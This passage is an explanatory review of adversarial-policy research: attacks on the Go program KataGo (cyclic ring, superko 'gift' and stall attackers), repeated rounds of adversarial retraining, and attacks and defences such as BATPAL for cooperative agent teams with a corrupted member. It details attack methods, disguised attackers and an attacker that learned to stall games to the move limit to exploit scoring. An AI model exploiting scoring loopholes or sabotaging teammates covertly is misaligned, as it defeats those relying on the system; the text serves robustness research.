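MinMax raised the safety cost of all four teams without lowering their rewards, so someone monitoring only the reward would have noticed nothing wrong. A safety limit often stops a team from taking a dangerous shortcut that would earn more reward, so pushing the team past the limit can raise both its reward and its safety cost.

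For two of the four teams, though, random noise raised the safety cost just as much as MinMax did. MinMax's advantage there was that it didn't lower the reward. For the other two teams, noise had almost no effect, and MinMax clearly caused the violations.

### What simulated teams leave untested

Nearly all these attackers were trained and tested in the same simulator, against the same victims. The ten-robot experiment shows that an attack learned in simulation can work on real robots, but it covers only one task and one kind of robot, and the attacker had trained against the same policies it later faced. Someone attacking a company's private fleet might have neither a copy of its policies nor an accurate simulator.

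The simulated teams also couldn't respond as an organisation would. No operator switched off a robot that kept driving away from the group, and no teammate asked for a second opinion before responding to a suspicious partner's actions. Ma and colleagues say that their attackers don't need to be stealthy. An attacker that had to look normal would have fewer options, and how much harm it could still do to a real team is unknown.

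Finally, the victims had usually trained together with the same algorithm, whereas a warehouse might combine robots from several manufacturers with human workers. These experiments don't test whether such a mixed team would rely less on unspoken conventions that an attacker could exploit, or whether it would have more misunderstandings even before an attack.

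## Experiments that retrain the victim and attack it again

Once a retrained victim stops training, its policy is fixed again, so the existence proof still applies and, under the same conditions, there is a best attack on it. Retraining can change only how much that attack earns and how hard it is to find. One round of retraining did little to protect the robot runner in You Shall Not Pass, where a new attacker won 88% of games and the first had won 86%. Researchers have since tried more thorough retraining in Go and in cooperative teams.

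### Why defending is harder than attacking

Write J(π, ρ) for the victim's expected return when the victim plays π and the attacker plays ρ. The attacker faces a known π, or at least one it can practise against, and solves

min over ρ of J(π, ρ).

The defender has to choose π before the attack arrives, so it solves a *max-min* problem:

max over π of [ min over ρ of J(π, ρ) ].

To evaluate even one candidate policy π, the defender has to find the best attack against it. In practice, the defender uses a learned attack instead, and so overestimates how robust π is. The defender may then choose a policy only because the attacker trained against it happened to be weak.

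The defender may need to randomise, even though the attacker doesn't, because the defender commits first. In rock-paper-scissors, a victim that retrains from one fixed move to another beats the previous attack every round but loses every round to the next one. It can avoid being exploited only by playing the equilibrium policy, which chooses each move with equal probability.

In Go, a perfect defender wouldn't need to randomise. Both players see the whole board and take turns, so working backwards from the end of the game would give a deterministic policy that no attack could exploit. Half a point in the scoring rules out draws, so one colour must have a forced win. An attacker that plays perfectly, and plays each colour equally often, would therefore win at least half its games against any victim. With a good defence, though, finding an attack that wins more often than that could take a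 great deal of computation.

A team of victims may score less if its members can't randomise together. Suppose two victims each choose one of two doors, and score 1 if they choose the same door and the attacker isn't guarding it. If they can share a coin toss, they score 0.5 on average whichever door the attacker guards. If each has to toss its own coin, both pick the unguarded door only a quarter of the time, so they average 0.25, and no other pair of independent policies guarantees more. If the attacker had to commit first, the victims could agree on a door and average 0.5 even if the attacker chose its door by coin toss. The order of commitment makes no difference in a finite two-player zero-sum game with randomised policies, but here the team can guarantee only half as much when it commits first without a shared coin.

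### What a defence has to withstand

Beating the old attacker doesn't show that the retrained victim can resist new ones. A proper test is to freeze the retrained victim and train new attackers against it from several starting points, because any single run may get stuck. If each run had a one in five chance of finding a weakness, three runs would all miss it about half the time, and bringing the chance of missing it below 5% would take 14 runs.

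The tester also has to state how much computation the attacker may use, since an attacker with unlimited computation could find the best attack on any Go program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, call a victim robust if training a successful attacker takes a large amount of computation, which they often express as a share of the computation used to train the victim. The share needed for a 50% win rate can't exceed 100%, because repeating the victim's training produces an equal opponent. An experiment gives only an upper limit on the computation needed, because somebody may find a more efficient way to train the attacker.

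Finally, the defence must not make the victim much worse against normal opponents. The blinded runner was immune to the blocker that lay on the ground, but it usually lost to a normal blocker that stood up.

Tseng and colleagues add a comparison with people. A program is not "human-robust" if an observer who knows how the game will go could reliably turn a loss into a win by handing single decisions to a person of ordinary skill who doesn't know how the game will go. The program doesn't have to win every game, only avoid blunders that a person would not make.

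### KataGo's training on positions with rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play training games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring.

Retraining the victim worked well against the original attacker. According to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network from May 2023 beat that attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without search. Wang and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the attacker, continuing its training from its existing weights, and it won 47% of games against the same network when the network searched with 4,096 visits.

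Tseng and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Wang's, repeated the test on later networks, which had received more than twice as much of this training. The original attacker never beat the network from December 2023, but new attackers did. The last column counts all of an attacker's training, including that of any older attacker it started from:

| KataGo network | New attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of KataGo's |
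|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | cyclic, "continuous" | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | cyclic, "continuous" | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | cyclic, "big" | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | cyclic, "big" | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the "big" attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring.

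Someone who already has an older attacker needs less computation than the percentages in the table indicate. Tseng and colleagues used 293 GPU-days to fine-tune the big attacker, or 0.7% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. The attacker's win rate was still rising when they stopped.

The extra training made KataGo harder to beat. The original attacker won 72% of games against the undefended network at 10 million visits, while the big attacker won 56% against the retrained network at 65,536 visits. However, the original attacker had trained against victims using up to 131,072 visits, and the big attacker against victims using at most 1,024, so some of the difference may come from the attackers' training.

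### The gift attack

The gift attack exploits the *superko* rule instead of a ring. The rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the attacker captures both. Normally KataGo could take one stone back at once, but here that would recreate the position from before KataGo added its stone, so the rule forbids it. The attacker has arranged the stones so that this exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life.

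The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with this rule and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet learned to build rings. During training, it also learned to prolong games to the move limit, where the software scored the board as it stood. When the team counted these games as losses, the share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero once the penalty was larger than for any ordinary defeat.

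Wu later found that older KataGo networks misevaluate these positions too, so training on rings did not cause the weakness. The first attackers had found an easier one to exploit. The gift attack becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If a new attack beats the defence, the defender can train against it too, and repeat this until attackers find no new attack that works. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting from the undefended KataGo network of June 2022 and the original cyclic attacker. In each round they first trained the victim, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the victim and fine-tuned the attacker against it.

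Each victim, playing with 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, though it rarely reached 100%. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

Victims and attackers from later rounds could both still beat their opponents from earlier rounds, so there was no sign of the cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors. The victims probably kept their old defences because games from every earlier round stayed in their training data. They improved, but nine rounds were not enough to exhaust the possible attacks.

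The final victim faced the ninth attacker, which no victim had trained against. It also faced two attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained separately, without access to the intermediate victims. The "atari" attacker started from the same early network as the gift attacker, and the "stall" attacker started from the original cyclic attacker.

| Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's training as a share of the victim's |
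|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Stall | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

For comparison, the original attacker won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. The final victim is clearly harder to beat when it searches a lot, but it may be no harder to attack when it searches little. At 256 visits, the atari attacker passed a 60% win rate after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker did against the undefended network.

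The victim's training compute in this table includes the compute used to train all the attackers it trained against. Someone who already had the eighth attacker would have needed only another 1,005 GPU-days to produce the ninth, or 3.6% of the victim's total.

All these attackers still capture rings. The rings differ in size and location, and especially in the size of the group of attacking stones inside them, which was very large in the second round and almost as small as possible in the ninth. These differences hardly matter to a person, because capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured works against every version. The victims had trained against many kinds of ring but didn't learn this general defence.

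The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against the victims they trained on, even at 16 visits. If the experiment had ended after the eighth round, that round's victim would have looked safe. But the ninth attacker beat that victim and every other one in the series, even at 4,096 visits, so the weaker attackers had most likely got stuck during training.

The nine rounds also weakened the victim's normal play. With both networks using 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of games to the June 2022 network it started from, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The final victim is probably still far stronger than any human in ordinary games, but the defence fails against new attackers.

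Because the attacks take so much more compute than the defences, Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or for training methods that generalise from fewer attacks. They also mention updating the victim while attackers are still learning. The victim would then no longer be fixed, and what an attacker had learned could stop working before it was useful.

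### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

Wu suspected that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once because its convolutional layers combine information only from neighbouring points. Other parts of the network pool information from the whole board, but only in summary form. A single layer of a *vision transformer* can directly combine information from any parts of the board, however far apart. If convolution caused the weakness, a Go program built on a transformer might not have it.

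Nobody had trained a strong Go program of this kind, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, which took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays about as well as the best humans, and it won two of its three games against professionals.

Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the program at 512 visits, even though novices can beat this attacker. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

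The fine-tuning took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. Including the original attacker's training raises the share to 467%. By that measure the transformer looks far more robust than KataGo, but only because its own training was so short. The fine-tuning used about as many GPU-days as other attackers did, so a budget should also be stated in absolute terms.

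The result shows that the weakness doesn't depend on convolution. The double counting that Wu described is still possible, since a transformer might also learn to add up liberties by passing totals along a group. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that meets only opponents with its own habits may never learn to judge rings. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, but they did not test it.

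*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two designs in one network and tests it on 24 recorded games with rings and against the original cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues call it more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the pure transformer before fine-tuning, so a low win rate for an old attacker is very weak evidence of how well a new one could do.

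### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

No published test appears to have trained a fresh attacker against any KataGo network later than May 2024, and the program has changed a great deal since. According to KataGo's release notes, a large new network joined the self-play run in April 2026, and version 1.17.0, released that July, was the first official version to support transformers. KataGo's developers describe the transformer models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and say self-play will switch to them too.

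Higher playing strength is not evidence that the weakness has gone, and neither is the new design, since the transformer of Tseng and colleagues still had it. But the newer networks may have trained on many more rings, and nobody has shown that they lose to an attacker. In August 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported a claim by Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing senseless moves, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. This resembles the cyclic attack, but without a named network and game records, we can't tell from it how KataGo's current networks would do.

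### Teams that estimate who is corrupted

Members of a team can stop trusting a teammate, an option that a lone Go program lacks. In the earlier scout game, a carrier who always follows a lying scout loses 10 every round, for a discounted total of −100 at γ = 0.9. Suppose the carrier learns after each round whether the advice was right, and an honest scout never errs. The carrier can then follow the advice until the first time it is wrong and toss a coin from then on. With this strategy, the team's expected total is at least −10 with a corrupted scout and still 100 with an honest one.

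Suspicion is harder to act on when honest teammates make mistakes. Suppose that 10% of scouts are corrupted and always lie, while honest ones are wrong 20% of the time. After one wrong answer, the chance that the scout is corrupted is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36%. A second wrong answer in a row raises it to 74%. A corrupted scout could delay being found out by sometimes telling the truth.

EIR-MAPPO, the defence that Li, Guo and colleagues proposed in their work on Byzantine teams, trains each agent to form a belief from its history about which teammates are corrupted, and to take that belief into account when choosing actions. During training, the corrupted agent tries to do as much harm as possible.

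Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, object that a real attacker may not aim to do the most harm possible, and that a faulty robot has no goal. A team trained only against the worst attacker may misread milder ones. The search for the worst attacker can also get stuck, so the team may never train against it.

Their method, BATPAL, sorts attackers by *severity*, which they measure with an ordinary team that has had no robustness training. If this reference team earns V_max without an attack, V_min under the worst attack and V under the attack in question, the severity is

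(V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min).

Suppose the reference team earns 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack. An attack that leaves it with 70 has a severity of 30/80, or 0.375. If severity is divided into four equal levels, this attack falls into the second, which covers attacks that leave the team with 60 to 80.

BATPAL trains one attacker per level. Each tries to do as much harm as possible to the team in training, while its effect on the reference team has to stay within its level. To enforce this, the attacker minimises

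V₁ − λ log(V₀ − l) − λ log(h − V₀),

where V₁ is the return of the team in training, V₀ is the return of the reference team, and l and h are the limits of the level. As V₀ approaches either limit, one of the logarithms falls towards minus infinity and the penalty grows without bound. Kazari and Dán prove that one version of this procedure converges, but their experiments use a version with PPO's clipping, which the proof doesn't cover.

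The team trains against all four attackers. Another network takes each agent's history and outputs probabilities for which teammate, if any, is corrupted and how severe the attack is.

Kazari and Dán also prove a limit on *regret*, the gap between what a team earns under an attack and the most that any team could earn under it. For a team trained against level k out of K, the regret is at most k(V_max − V_min)/K, or 40 points for the second level in the example. The reference team meets the same limit without any robustness training, because a second-level attack by definition leaves it with at least 60 points and no team can earn more than 100. The limit is therefore not evidence that the training helps.

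### How BATPAL and EIR-MAPPO did against other attackers

The evidence for BATPAL comes from experiments in four games. The table shows how often a team of five soldiers won a StarCraft II battle when one of the five was corrupted. "Two-speed" is Liu and colleagues' defence, in which the attacker learns faster than the victim. The last column shows the results for a team that trained against that row's attack and knew to expect it.

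| Attack | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Two-speed | No defence | Team that knows the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| BATPAL's most severe attacker | 70% | 7% | 5% | 0% | 73% |
| EIR-MAPPO's attacker | 38% | 20% | 4% | 0% | 65% |
| Two-speed method's attacker | 50% | 15% | 64% | 8% | 69% |
| New, maximum harm | 72% | 35% | 22% | 0% | 75% |
| New, partly disguised | 52% | 27% | 12% | 10% | 83% |
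| New, more disguised | 71% | 56% | 57% | 38% | 90% |

The two-speed team won 64% of battles against the attacker from its own training, but only 5% against BATPAL's most severe attacker. EIR-MAPPO also did worse against BATPAL's attacker than against the one from its own training. A team can therefore do much better against the attacker it trained with than in its worst case, as the victims in Go did.

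BATPAL won more often than the other two defences against all three new attackers. It came within 3 points of the team that knew the attack when the attacker aimed for maximum harm, but lagged that team by 31 points when the attacker was partly disguised. Kazari and Dán describe BATPAL's performance against unseen attacks as almost free of regret, which fits the first result but not the second.

The new attackers learned against a team with fixed policies, but it is unclear from the paper's main text which team that was. If it was not the finished BATPAL team, these results show only that BATPAL copes with unfamiliar attackers. BATPAL would still need to be tested against attackers trained specifically against it, with a stated budget, and each competing defence would need the same test. Some defences assume an attacker with limited opportunities, as in the 2025 Wolfpack attack that Kazari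 and Dán cite. These defences would also need to be tested with a larger budget.

Without an attack, BATPAL did at least as well as the undefended team in all four games, so it did meet the requirement of not harming normal play. EIR-MAPPO did not always meet it. In a food-gathering game, it earned about 0.60 per episode without an attack, compared with 0.73 for the undefended team.

Kazari and Dán also removed parts of BATPAL to see which ones matter. Without the belief network, the StarCraft team's win rate against the new maximum-harm attacker fell from 72% to 33%. A team told the attacker's true identity and severity level during training did hardly better, winning 34% of the time. Kazari and Dán suggest that a severity level doesn't identify the actual attack, so being certain of the level can mislead a team that meets an unfamiliar attacker.

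In another variant, the team trained against four fixed attackers that differed in how much harm they did and how well they hid it. This team won 42% of battles against the maximum-harm attacker and 14% against the partly disguised one, compared with 72% and 52% for the full method. Training against varied attackers did not protect the team when those attackers couldn't adapt to what it learned.
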